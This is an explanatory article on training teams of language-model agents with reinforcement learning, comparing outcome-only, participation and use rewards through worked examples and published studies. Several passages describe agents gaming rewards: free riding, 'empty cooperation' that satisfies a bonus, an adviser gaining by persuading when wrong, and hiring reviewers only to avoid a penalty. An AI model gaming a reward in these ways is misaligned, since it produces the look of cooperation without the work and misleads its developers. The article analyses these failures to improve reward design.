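# Training language-model agents to cooperate: rewards for using a partner's output correctly

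## How language-model agents work together and are trained

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and messages, to finish a task. To repair a program, an agent might search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the errors and try again, without a person prompting each step. Developers often put several agents on one task, and some train them together by reinforcement learning, which changes a model according to the scores its attempts receive.

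Developers who train agents as a team must choose what to reward. The simplest choice is to reward only the final result. They can also add a reward for cooperation, such as sending messages. A more selective option is to reward an agent for using another agent's output correctly, which means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

A team can be as small as two models comparing answers to a quiz question, or it can be very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents with a shared database that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is a proof written so that a computer can check every step.

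### How agents pass work to one another

An agent's partners are the other agents on the same task whose messages, answers or files it can see. In a discussion between equals, each agent answers the question alone, reads its partners' answers and then answers again. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained small models in this format, with a majority vote after the last turn. Discussion did little to help three untrained agents, which scored 67.7% on a set of school mathematics problems in the first turn, 68.8% in the second and 64.0% in the third.

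Agents with equal roles can also hold different information. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave each agent part of a table of ratings and asked the team to find the option with the highest total, so the agents had to pool what they knew.

In an adviser-solver pair, the solver does the task and the adviser comments on it. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), a small adviser reads the task and learns to write advice for the solver, which produces the answer. The solver is a frozen partner, meaning that its weights do not change while the other agent trains.

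In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a solver working alone completed 54.1% of 168,990 tasks, including software, command-line and science problems. When the developers reran every failed task with an adviser, the total rose to 73.0%. This design overstates the benefit of advice. The adviser could see private information about each task, and it worked only on tasks the solver had already failed, so it could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. The solver would probably also have completed some of those tasks on a second attempt without advice.

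In larger teams, a lead agent usually hands out the work. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the lead creates helpers, each of which starts either fresh or with a copy of the lead's work so far. All of them edit the same copy of the code. A message reaches a busy helper at its next step, and at the end the lead reviews and tests the combined changes. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar layout, with a "CEO" agent that can hire up to eight specialists and a message board where they all post. The agents, such as a "data engineer" and a "quantitative analyst", differ only in their input text, which contains each agent's role description, messages and history. They all run on the same weights, so training on one agent's work changes every agent.

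Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, identifies six recurring arrangements of agents and notes that production systems typically combine two or three of them. A team is not always the better choice, and Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) guides developers on when to use fewer helper agents.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

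The basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning is older than language models, and Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad (2019), in *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. At each time step an agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*, which is a number. Its policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

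J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including everything each agent wrote and did. Often the only reward comes at the end of the rollout, when a program checks the answer.

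Trainers subtract a baseline, roughly the score they expected, from the raw score and call the difference the advantage. They do this because a raw score is a poor guide to what should change. If a model solves a task every time, one more success is no reason to alter it. The advantage is A(*s*,*a*) = Q(*s*,*a*) − V(*s*), where V(*s*) is the expected total reward from state *s* and Q(*s*,*a*) is the expected total reward after taking action *a* there. In practice, the baseline comes from a second network that predicts rewards, or from the average score of several attempts at the same task.

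The update then moves the model's weights θ in proportion to A · ∇θ log π(*a*|*s*). The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more probable, so the update makes the action more likely if the advantage A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a solver attempts one problem four times and gets it right twice. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the baseline is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. When each attempt gets a single advantage, training raises the probability of everything the solver wrote in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of everything it wrote in the two failures. If the solver ignored good advice in a successful attempt and still got the right answer, training makes it slightly more likely to ignore advice again.

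Such accidents should mostly cancel out over many attempts, but this may happen slowly because a long rollout with many agents contains many decisions and ends in only one score. Zhang argues, without a formal proof, that the signal for any single decision gets harder to tell from noise as the rollout grows. Working out how much each agent or message contributed to a shared result is called credit assignment.

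When several agents learn at once, each one also faces partners whose behaviour keeps changing. Freezing the partner removes this problem but can teach an agent not to cooperate, as Park and colleagues illustrate with a toy game without language models. In the game, offering a tentative idea earns less immediately than giving a conventional answer, but enough tentative ideas from the group earn everyone a larger reward. An agent that optimised its play against a partner with a fixed 50 to 70% chance of cooperating tended not to cooperate. When the researchers instead computed the strategies of two agents that adapt to each other, cooperation was much more common. This result is one argument for joint training, which updates two or more agents, or one model playing all the roles, on the episodes they produce together.

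Agents working on the same task can have different goals. In training, the reward determines these goals, regardless of any instructions about teamwork in the prompt. Agents that all receive the same reward form a team with one shared goal. If one agent gains only what another loses, they are competitors. Mixed-motive settings fall between these two cases because the agents' interests partly overlap.

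Designers can easily create a mixed-motive setting by accident. For example, if an adviser earns a point whenever the solver adopts its answer, both agents do well when the answer is right, but the adviser still gains by being persuasive when it is wrong. Any bonus that goes to only one agent carries some of this risk.

### Where a reward can attach

With the different kinds of payment written side by side, the reward for a rollout is

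R = R_team + b·P + c·U.

R_team depends on the team's result. P, the participation bonus, depends on whether the agents interacted, and U, the use reward, depends on whether an agent used its partner's output correctly. P and U are both cooperation bonuses, and the weights b and c set how much they count. When b and c are both zero, the formula is an outcome-only reward.

Zarov and colleagues come close to the outcome-only case. They add up all the agents' task rewards, turn the sum into a single advantage, and apply it to every token that any agent wrote. Their adjustments include penalties for faulty tool calls and for using fewer specialists than the team's budget allows. The second penalty mildly encourages interaction.

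*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* is a clearer example of rewarding interaction. Its team reward combines task performance with a bonus that encourages delegation and communication. A participation bonus alone rewards useless messages as much as useful ones. This design also penalizes slow completion, which works against the bonus because messages and waiting take time.

A reward for using a partner's output correctly needs a standard of correct use, and researchers have chosen different ones. Park and colleagues compare agents' answers with the truth. An agent gets a bonus for moving from a wrong answer to a right one when most of its partners were already right, and a penalty for abandoning a right answer. Chen and colleagues score an agent's choice by how likely it is to be best given what the agent has been told, and separately check that the agent added up the ratings correctly. An agent can therefore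 score well for a choice that turns out wrong, if the choice was reasonable given the information it had.

### A solver and an adviser

A small example helps compare these rewards numerically. A solver working alone is right on 60% of tasks, and an adviser is right on 70%. Their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give different answers. The solver gives a first answer, sees the adviser's answer, and then either accepts the adviser's answer as its final one or rejects it and keeps its first answer.

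Since the errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the other combinations follow in the same way. Out of 100 tasks:

| First answers | Tasks | Right in the end if the solver accepts | Right in the end if the solver rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Only the adviser right | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Only the solver right | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 |
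| Total | 100 | 70 | 60 |

A solver that always accepts the adviser's answer scores 70%, the same as the adviser alone, while one that never accepts it stays at 60%. A solver with perfect judgement would accept in the 28 tasks where only the adviser is right and reject in the 18 where only the solver is right. With the 42 tasks where both are right, it would score 88%. Both are wrong in the remaining 12 tasks, so a solver that can only choose between the two answers would fail them, though one that worked out a third answer might get a few right.

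A solver can respond to advice in four ways. It can accept right advice or reject wrong advice, and both count as correct use. It can also reject right advice and miss a correction, or accept wrong advice and be misled. A use reward is meant to capture the gap between 70% and 88%.

An outcome-only reward already favours perfect judgement here, because it rewards right final answers. But how well the solver weighs the advice changes the score in only 46 of the 100 tasks. Training could also settle on always accepting the advice. When the two answers differ, the adviser is right 48% of the time and the solver 31%, so a solver that cannot tell good advice from bad does best by deferring.

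The same arithmetic covers a solver with imperfect judgement. Let *a* be the share of right corrections that the solver accepts, and *k* the share of its own right answers that it keeps when the adviser is wrong. Its accuracy in per cent is then 42 + 28*a* + 18*k*. A solver that chose at random at every disagreement would score 65%, below the 70% it would get by always deferring. A solver that accepts 80% of right corrections has to keep at least 31% of its own right answers when the adviser is wrong to match that 70%.

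Existing models make both kinds of mistake. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then again after seeing peers' answers. A single wrong peer overturned 11.2% of right answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 42.5% on a test of factual recall. Models that abandon a right answer tend to copy their partner's wrong one, as they did in 49 of 51 cases in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026).

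An agent that reads its partner's reasoning can still adopt a wrong answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) identifies 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the full reasoning. In 30% of those cases the agent went from wrong to right, in 34% from right to wrong, and in the rest from one wrong answer to another.

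Making a model more stubborn does not close the gap. Hussain and Nielbo measured both shares, calling *k* Resistance and *a* Receptivity, and found that instructions which raised one lowered the other. The strongest published method they tested added 7.9 points of Resistance on the multiple-choice test and cost 15.3 points of Receptivity. Put into the formula above, that trade would lower the team's accuracy by about 2.9 points. (The models in that comparison faced four unanimous peers and not a single adviser, so the figure is only illustrative.)

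Asking the models to reason through the question before answering worked better, raising Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6, which would add about 4 points in the example. It worked only in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. On hard science questions and factual recall, reasoning had the same tradeoff as the other methods. A use reward can reinforce a solver's correct judgments about advice, but the solver still needs some way to make them.

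## Paying every agent for the team's result

An outcome-only reward scores the team's answer and not the agents' judgements about one another, so the trainer needs only a program that checks the answer, and nobody has to decide which agents helped. However, an agent's reward may have little to do with what that agent did.

### How one score reaches every agent

Most of this work adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers introduced for training single models on mathematics. For a team, it works like this:

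1. The team attempts one task several times, starting afresh each time. These rollouts form a group.
2. A program scores the final result of each rollout.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.
4. The trainer applies the resulting advantage to every token that any agent wrote in that rollout.

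Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of small models with no leader and no assigned roles. They write the advantage of team *g* as

A_g = (R_g − R̄) / (σ_R + ε),

where R_g is the team's reward, R̄ and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Prompts, tool outputs and messages from partners serve only as context. The update changes the probability of what an agent wrote, never of what it read.

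Suppose a solver and an adviser attempt a task four times and succeed once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failed attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Rollout | What the solver did | What the adviser did | Reward | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved the task alone | Nothing useful | 1 | +1.73 |
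| 2 | Ignored the advice and failed | Gave correct advice | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Made a mistake | Repeated the mistake | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Ran out of time | Nothing useful | 0 | −0.58 |

In the first rollout, training reinforces the adviser's empty messages as strongly as the solver's solution. In the second, it makes the adviser's correct advice less likely, so this group alone would train the adviser not to help.

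Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives rare successes more weight. If a share *p* of the rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). A single success gets 1.73 in a group of four rollouts and 3.87 in a group of sixteen. The same advantage applies to everything the agents wrote in that rollout, including irrelevant text. If all the rollouts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

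### Free riding and noisy credit

The adviser's undeserved credit should mostly cancel out over many groups if good advice helps. Jha and colleagues rely on this argument when they choose not to estimate each agent's contribution. They reason that training reinforces behaviour that distinguishes successful teams from failed ones, while the effects on behaviour common to both cancel out.

Learning from the team's result whether one agent helped can take a lot of data. Suppose a team succeeds in 50% of rollouts when the adviser works and in 45% when it idles. The standard deviation of the reward is about 0.5, so the adviser's average advantage is only 0.1 higher when it works than when it idles, while chance moves the advantage of any single rollout by about 1. It would take roughly 800 rollouts of each kind for the difference to be two standard errors above zero, so training can easily miss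 the adviser's contribution even though it is useful.

Under a purely shared reward, an agent gains nothing by idling, but training does very little to push it to work. Free riding (contributing little while receiving the shared reward) can therefore arise without any incentive for it.

Rewarding every agent for the team's result can discourage work when each agent is also penalized for its own effort. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), simple game-playing agents, which were not language models, cooked together in a small grid world. They shared 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, but each agent individually lost 0.2 points for its movements and 2 for collisions. With standard independent learning, all 30 training runs ended with one agent standing still and sharing the reward for its partner's work. Penalizing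 each language-model agent for the tokens it uses would create the same incentive.

Jha and colleagues instead penalize the whole team for the tokens it uses. The reward for a success is 1 minus a quarter of the fraction of its token allowance that the team used. A failure gets 0 regardless of length, so a failing team gains nothing by giving up early. In a team of four that would otherwise use its full allowance, one agent that stays silent raises the reward for a success from 0.75 to about 0.81. Its work therefore raises the team's expected reward only if it increases the success rate by more than about 8% in relative terms. That threshold seems a reasonable way to discourage useless messages, although it also discourages small but real contributions.

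Something similar to free riding occurs when a single model writes several candidate answers that share a reward. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) describes how standard GRPO can then reinforce wrong candidates, and fixes this by dividing the reward according to each candidate's marginal contribution. This is harder to do for a team because agents build on one another's work, so measuring an agent's contribution requires estimating what the result would have been without it. Counterfactual rewards are based on that estimate.

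Rewarding each agent only for its own success can also fail. Jha and colleagues gave each of four agents a private number and counted the team as successful if any agent submitted the complete sorted list. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself. Sending a number helps only the sender's partners, so agents with individual rewards increasingly waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many ended up never sending them.

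In a second task, where the agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit, individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones. Any agent could find the exit alone, and a report from a partner helped it earn its own reward. A shared reward matters most when an agent's contribution is useful only to another agent.

### Which attempts to compare

An advantage depends on a good comparison between responses, which is harder to make when agents take several turns. MAGRPO, the method in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compares whole joint responses. Each agent is a separate model that writes a group of responses at every turn. The first response from each agent makes up one joint response, the second from each makes up another, and so on. For each joint response, the trainer adds up the team's rewards from that turn to the end, subtracts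 the group mean, and gives every agent the result as its advantage. MAGRPO does not divide by the spread, so total rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 produce advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

They tested it on pairs of small models. In one writing task, one model wrote a short summary of a post while its partner wrote a longer one. After training, the pair earned 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 36.7% for a single untrained model about the size of the two combined. This is weak evidence of better writing, because the reward measured the lengths of the texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words. Most of the gain came from meeting the length requirements, which the prompts had not conveyed well but the models could learn through training.

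The coding task is more informative. One model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, with no messages between them. On a set of problems chosen because they divide naturally, the untrained pair passed 40.1% of the tests. Training raised this to 71.2%, and to 75.0% when the models got a second turn with error reports. A single model slightly larger than the two combined reached 66.7% after training, without a second turn.

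However, the coding reward included a bonus, on top of the reward for the outcome, when the main function properly called and used the helper function. On the standard problem set, where many tasks are too simple to split, Liu and colleagues found that this arrangement pushed the models towards empty cooperation, such as a main function that merely wraps the helper, so they built the second problem set.

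Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stronger-MAS* that comparing whole rollouts becomes unfair after the first turn. By then each agent's prompt includes what its partners wrote earlier, so the prompt differs between rollouts. A programmer that receives good tests from a partner will tend to score better than one that receives bad tests, even if both write equally good code.

The AT-GRPO method compares candidate responses separately for each agent at each turn. An agent writes four responses to the same prompt, and the trainer scores them against one another. The best one joins the rollout, and the next agent writes four candidates in reply. A partner's earlier contribution to the score is the same for all four, so subtracting the mean score removes it.

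Zhao and colleagues add a score for each role to the team's score. In programming tasks, the agent that writes tests gets a higher reward when a program known to be correct passes them. A tester that does nothing would lose this part of its reward, so the design reduces free riding partly by rewarding more than the team's final result.

They trained teams with ordinary GRPO as well, which helps to separate the effect of the new comparison from the effect of training a team at all. These are the success rates, in per cent, for a model with 8 billion parameters playing all the roles:

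| Task | Trained single agent | Untrained team | Team with ordinary GRPO | Team with AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 |
| Planning a path on a grid | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| CodeContests, competitive programming | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

The finer comparison made a very large difference in Sokoban and none in path planning. In competitive programming, the team trained with ordinary GRPO did worse than the untrained team, while the team trained with AT-GRPO did about as well as the untrained one. In mathematics, the team could run code and the single agent could not, which probably explains much of the gap between them before training.

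The strongest evidence for joint training comes from path planning with a smaller model. The team solved 96% of the tasks when Zhao and colleagues trained the two roles together, compared with 16% when they trained the roles separately and then combined them. Swapping the two jointly trained models between roles reduced the success rate to 6%, so each had learned a specific job.

### Avalon-M1

These experiments used small models in teams of two or a few more. Developers of larger systems have often avoided training every agent on a shared score. Zarov and colleagues report that the team behind Kimi K2.5 froze the helper agents and trained only the lead, because it was unclear which agent deserved credit and training was unstable. Zarov and colleagues' own model, Avalon-M1-Mini, is the strongest evidence so far that a shared score can be enough.

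The same model plays both the CEO and its specialists. It has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. The trainer sets a limit of at most eight hires for each rollout. Agents can post on the message board, write to a shared archive, and read the complete record of what any teammate has done. They choose which channels to follow closely.

Zarov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 38,374 example runs from another model. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning across 147 environments, including software construction, financial trading, scientific research and games. They compared rollouts in groups of 16 and dropped the groups in which every rollout scored the same. To deal with noisy credit assignment, they used large batches, with 200 groups per update at the start and up to 900 later.

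A limit on running time gives the team a reason to work in parallel. A shared reward alone does not depend on speed, so one agent that takes ten hours gets the same reward as ten agents that reach the same result in one. Zarov and colleagues stopped each rollout after two hours at the start of training and after just over five by the end, with no extra reward for finishing early. They favoured tasks with partial scores, such as the share of tests a program passes, so that a team cut off early still learned something. With the limit, delegation raises the reward when it gets more done before the deadline, but planning and messaging take time that the agents could have spent on the task.

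The reward still doesn't depend only on the outcome, because it includes a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows. Zarov and colleagues added the penalty to force the model to learn in teams, and it applies whether or not the extra specialists would help. The shared score may be enough to teach agents how to organise, but this experiment cannot show that it would have taught them to form teams without the penalty.

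Over the 200 steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with improvement on 12 of them. That average covers the model working alone and with up to two, four or eight hires, so it mixes better teamwork with better individual work. Judging cooperation requires comparing the finished model's scores across these four settings.

With a budget of eight hires, the trained model did better than it did alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average gain over all 16 was 3.6 points. Two other models, which had not trained in this system, did worse with hired agents than alone on 12 of the 16. Training evidently taught the model to use the agents it hired, although Zarov and colleagues point out that the other models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar tools.

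Eight hires also use far more computation than one agent. Zarov and colleagues ran two controls on 14 benchmarks. In the first, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the second, eight agents worked independently, and then the same model read all eight attempts and chose one. The scores are in per cent:

| Benchmark | One agent | Up to eight hires | One agent, same tokens | Eight independent agents |
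|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Hard software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
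| Average of all 14 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

On average, the organisation is less than a point ahead of either control. On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, letting one agent think more recovered about four fifths of the gain. The organisation has a clearer advantage on work that agents can divide and combine, such as the tasks in JobBench. Independent agents do better when one lucky attempt is enough and the selector can identify it, as in searching for an obscure fact.

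The main benefit is speed. Zarov and colleagues estimated running times by replaying each run at fixed processing speeds, and found that the organisation took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens and a little over half as long as the independent agents. An olympiad proof took 48 minutes instead of 132. This is roughly what the training encouraged, since the time limit rewarded getting more done before a deadline.

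Hiring too many agents may explain the losses on coding, which are surprising because programmers are used to working in teams. On the software repair benchmark, the score rose from 27.5% for one agent to 35.3% with a budget of two hires, then fell to 29.4% with four and 23.5% with eight. Agents who edit the same files can get in each other's way, which is more likely when there are more of them. The penalty for unfilled positions may have made things worse by teaching the CEO to use its whole budget instead of stopping at two hires.

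### What the organisation learned

Training changed how Avalon-M1's teams organized their work, even though the reward didn't specify a good way to organize it. In 15 environments where teams build software, lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of hires. Early in training, every specialist usually reported directly to the CEO. Later, teams more often had a lead who built the first version, while others extended, tested or reviewed it.

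Unlike typical managers, these leads made about twice as many tool calls on the work itself as other specialists did, and spent only 6.5% of their calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Specialists read the lead's record of work 15 times as often as another colleague's. Opening plans changed accordingly, with the share that split the building work by component falling from 71% to 36% and the share that had one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers, rising from 22% to 49%.

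Agents also checked each other's work more often. The share of rollouts with at least one peer review, meaning a message that evaluates a colleague's work and gives a verdict, rose from 40% to 67%. Offers or plans to help appeared in 10% of team rollouts at the start and close to 60% near the end.

Zarov and colleagues compared the share of working time that teams spent on coordination across rollouts within the same group. Teams that coordinated very little or very heavily scored below average. The best share was between 5 and 15% for small teams and between 15 and 20% for large ones. This suggests that training on a single shared score could favor a sensible amount of coordination without identifying which agent's message had helped.

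It is less clear whether the new habits improved the results. Zarov and colleagues never tested the teams without the leads or without the reviews, and they leave open how each affected performance. The hierarchy was most visible in software, where the largest teams gained least on the held-out tests. An agent could have learned to hire reviewers because reviews catch errors, or because unfilled positions incur a penalty and reviewers can fill them without doing harm.

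Free riding is also hard to rule out. In long tasks, the number of lines of code grew with the number of specialists *N* as N^0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. Free riding would produce such slow growth, but so could the fixed targets in many tasks, which limit how much code anyone needs to write. In open-ended tasks, output grew faster, as N^0.66. *N* also leaves out the CEO, who may write code too, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Measuring free riding properly would require an estimate of each agent's contribution, which the method was designed to do without.

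### Cooperation or extra computation

A team of ten can beat a single agent just by making ten attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents add by also talking to each other. The study used a 27-billion-parameter model with no special training for teamwork on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and writing formal proofs. Each agent had 12 hours and a program to score every attempt. In the teams of ten, agents had no roles or manager and shared their findings on a forum.

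A team of ten agents did better on average than the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. On one task, classifying the nodes of a graph, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points, the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. Taking the best of ten separate attempts accounts for 17.0 points, or 63%, of the team's 26.9-point lead over a lone agent, which leaves 9.9 points for cooperation.

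A simple model explains why repeated attempts are such a strong competitor. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* independent attempts is

μ + σ·a_N,

where a_N is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for ten draws and grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N). For the graph task, with a standard deviation of 11.8, the model predicts 52.1 + 1.54 × 11.8 = 70.3 for the best of ten, close to the measured 69.1. Cooperation has to raise the average by more than this selection bonus to be worthwhile.

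Working in teams often improves results, but only in small groups. Using 100 agents, Wang and colleagues got better results from ten separate teams of ten than from 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They ran a single team of 100 on four tasks, and it trailed the ten small teams on all four by 8 to 30%. On two of those tasks, it also scored below the best of the 100 independent agents. A single large team gets only one attempt, and its members tend to copy one another and settle on one solution.

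Adding a manager also lowered scores on three tasks. Teams in which one agent assigned all the work did worse than both the teams without a manager and the independent agents. This does not necessarily conflict with the hierarchy in Avalon-M1, because the workers in these teams could share findings only through the manager and often had to wait for it, while Avalon-M1's specialists could read each other's work directly.

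None of this shows what training for teamwork adds. Wang and colleagues did not train their agents. Zarov and colleagues did, but they lacked the computing power to train a single-agent version on the same environments for comparison. Their controls match the computation used to answer a question but not the computation used in training, and about 90% of the training tokens came from team rollouts. A model that had spent all that training working alone might have been a stronger baseline.

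Jha and colleagues ran this missing comparison on a small scale. In their maze task, they trained teams of four and single agents on the same problems, with the same number of agent attempts per update and the same token allowance for each agent. They then compared the teams with equal numbers of the independently trained agents, counting a success if any one of them found the exit. With four agents, the team's lead was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. With six, the team led by about seven percentage points, which was significant after the same correction. When messages were turned off but the shared reward was kept, a team of four did 19 points worse because agents went back to searching rooms their partners had already explored.

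This is direct evidence that cooperation trained with a shared reward can beat independent attempts, though it comes from one training run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model in an artificial maze. The advantage also depended on the agents being trained, before reinforcement learning, on demonstrations in which teams exchanged useful messages. Without those demonstrations, the trained team of four had no significant advantage over four independent agents.

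## Bonuses for delegating, communicating and contributing

A shared reward can teach agents to work together only if they sometimes try to do so during training. To get their models to try, Jha and colleagues first showed them demonstrations of teamwork. Other developers add a participation bonus, which an agent earns by handing work to a helper or sending a message, whether or not this improves the result.

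The bonus is meant for models that already work well alone and so rarely delegate. Suppose a model delegates in 1% of its rollouts. Only about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts will then include any delegation, and the rest will contain no evidence about whether it helps. The first attempts will probably also go badly, because the model has had no practice in briefing a helper or combining results. If it solves 60% of tasks alone and 50% when it delegates clumsily, training on results alone makes delegation even rarer, although a practised team might solve 75%. A bonus of 0.15 raises the average reward for clumsy delegation from 0.50 to 0.65, above the 0.60 for working alone, so the model keeps practising.

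The entropy bonus is an older and less specific way to keep a model trying different options in reinforcement learning. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over several choices. With two options, entropy is 0.06 when the model picks one of them 1% of the time and 0.69 when it picks each half the time, so the bonus pushes towards an even split. It does this for every choice, including ones unrelated to teamwork. *MultiPrompter* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2023), an early system in which several language models took turns writing a single prompt for an image generator, used an entropy bonus.

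### How the bonus enters the score

A participation bonus must be tied to an event that a program can detect in the rollout record, such as a call to the tool that creates a helper. In the reward R_team + b·P, P can be 1 if the event happened at least once and 0 otherwise, or it can be the number of events, so that each extra helper or message increases the reward.

Suppose a solved task is worth 1 point and an agent succeeds 60% of the time, with or without a helper. Delegating adds a bonus of 0.10, and a penalty for slowness subtracts 0.04 for the time spent waiting for the helper.

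| | Works alone | Delegates, no effect on success | Delegates, success falls to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Bonus | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Latency penalty | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

With the bonus, delegating gets 0.06 more reward than working alone when it doesn't change the success rate. It increases the expected reward unless it lowers the success rate by more than 6 percentage points, whereas without the bonus it would have to raise the success rate by more than 4 points. Avalon-M1's penalty for hiring too few specialists distorts the choice in the same way.

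A small bonus can also have a large effect on training. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so even a small difference in reward can produce a large advantage. If four rollouts all fail and one of them delegated, the rewards are 0.10, 0, 0 and 0. The delegating rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had been the only one to solve the task. On tasks that are much too hard or too easy for the model, the bonus may be all it learns from. Trainers can avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation, or by dropping groups with identical task scores before they add the bonus.

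### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

The Chinese company DeepSeek released *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* in September 2026. The team reward includes a collaboration bonus and a penalty for what DeepSeek calls derived latency.

Derived latency is an estimate of how long the team's work had to take. The trainer draws a graph of everything that happened in the rollout, with an arrow wherever one event had to wait for another. Each event gets a cost,

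cost = tokens read / reading speed + tokens written / writing speed + time spent running tools,

and the derived latency is the total cost of the most expensive chain of dependent events. The two speeds are fixed, so the penalty depends less on how busy the servers happened to be during training.

For example, a lead agent might plan for 2 minutes, give one helper 10 minutes of work and a second helper 6 minutes, and then spend 3 minutes combining the results. If the helpers work at the same time, the longest chain is 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 minutes. If the second helper has to wait for the first one's output, the chain grows to 21 minutes. The penalty therefore encourages the lead to divide work into independent parts.

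However, a third helper that spent 5 minutes on something useless would leave the longest chain at 15 minutes. Because the penalty covers time and not total work, it may not discourage useless helpers that run in parallel. In the earlier example, if the bonus were given per helper, three useless helpers running in parallel would add 0.30 to the reward, and the penalty would still be only 0.04.

DeepSeek compared teams with single agents on two sets of programming tasks, stopping each rollout at a deadline. The first set was the 172 ProgramBench tasks whose reference solution passes at least 95% of the hidden tests. DeepSeek ran each task up to three times, and the score is the share of rollouts that also passed at least 95% of those tests. The second set was the public tasks that need no GPU from FrontierSWE v2, a harder benchmark. For these, DeepSeek reported the mean score over five attempts.

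| Benchmark | Deadline | Team (%) | Single agent (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 1 hour | 13.59 | 12.79 | 0.80 |
| ProgramBench | 8 hours | 30.04 | 20.39 | 9.65 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 1 hour | 13.50 | 10.50 | 3.00 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 20 hours | 32.90 | 28.20 | 4.70 |

The teams were ahead at every deadline on both benchmarks. On ProgramBench, the difference at one hour is about four rollouts out of 516 and could easily be chance. The difference at eight hours is about 50 rollouts, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The teams' score peaked at eight hours, although the deadlines went up to twelve.

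On ProgramBench, the teams' lead over the single agent grew with more time. If speed were their main advantage, the lead should have shrunk as the single agent caught up. The teams may have gained more from the extra work that several agents can do, or from each agent having less to keep track of, than from finishing sooner.

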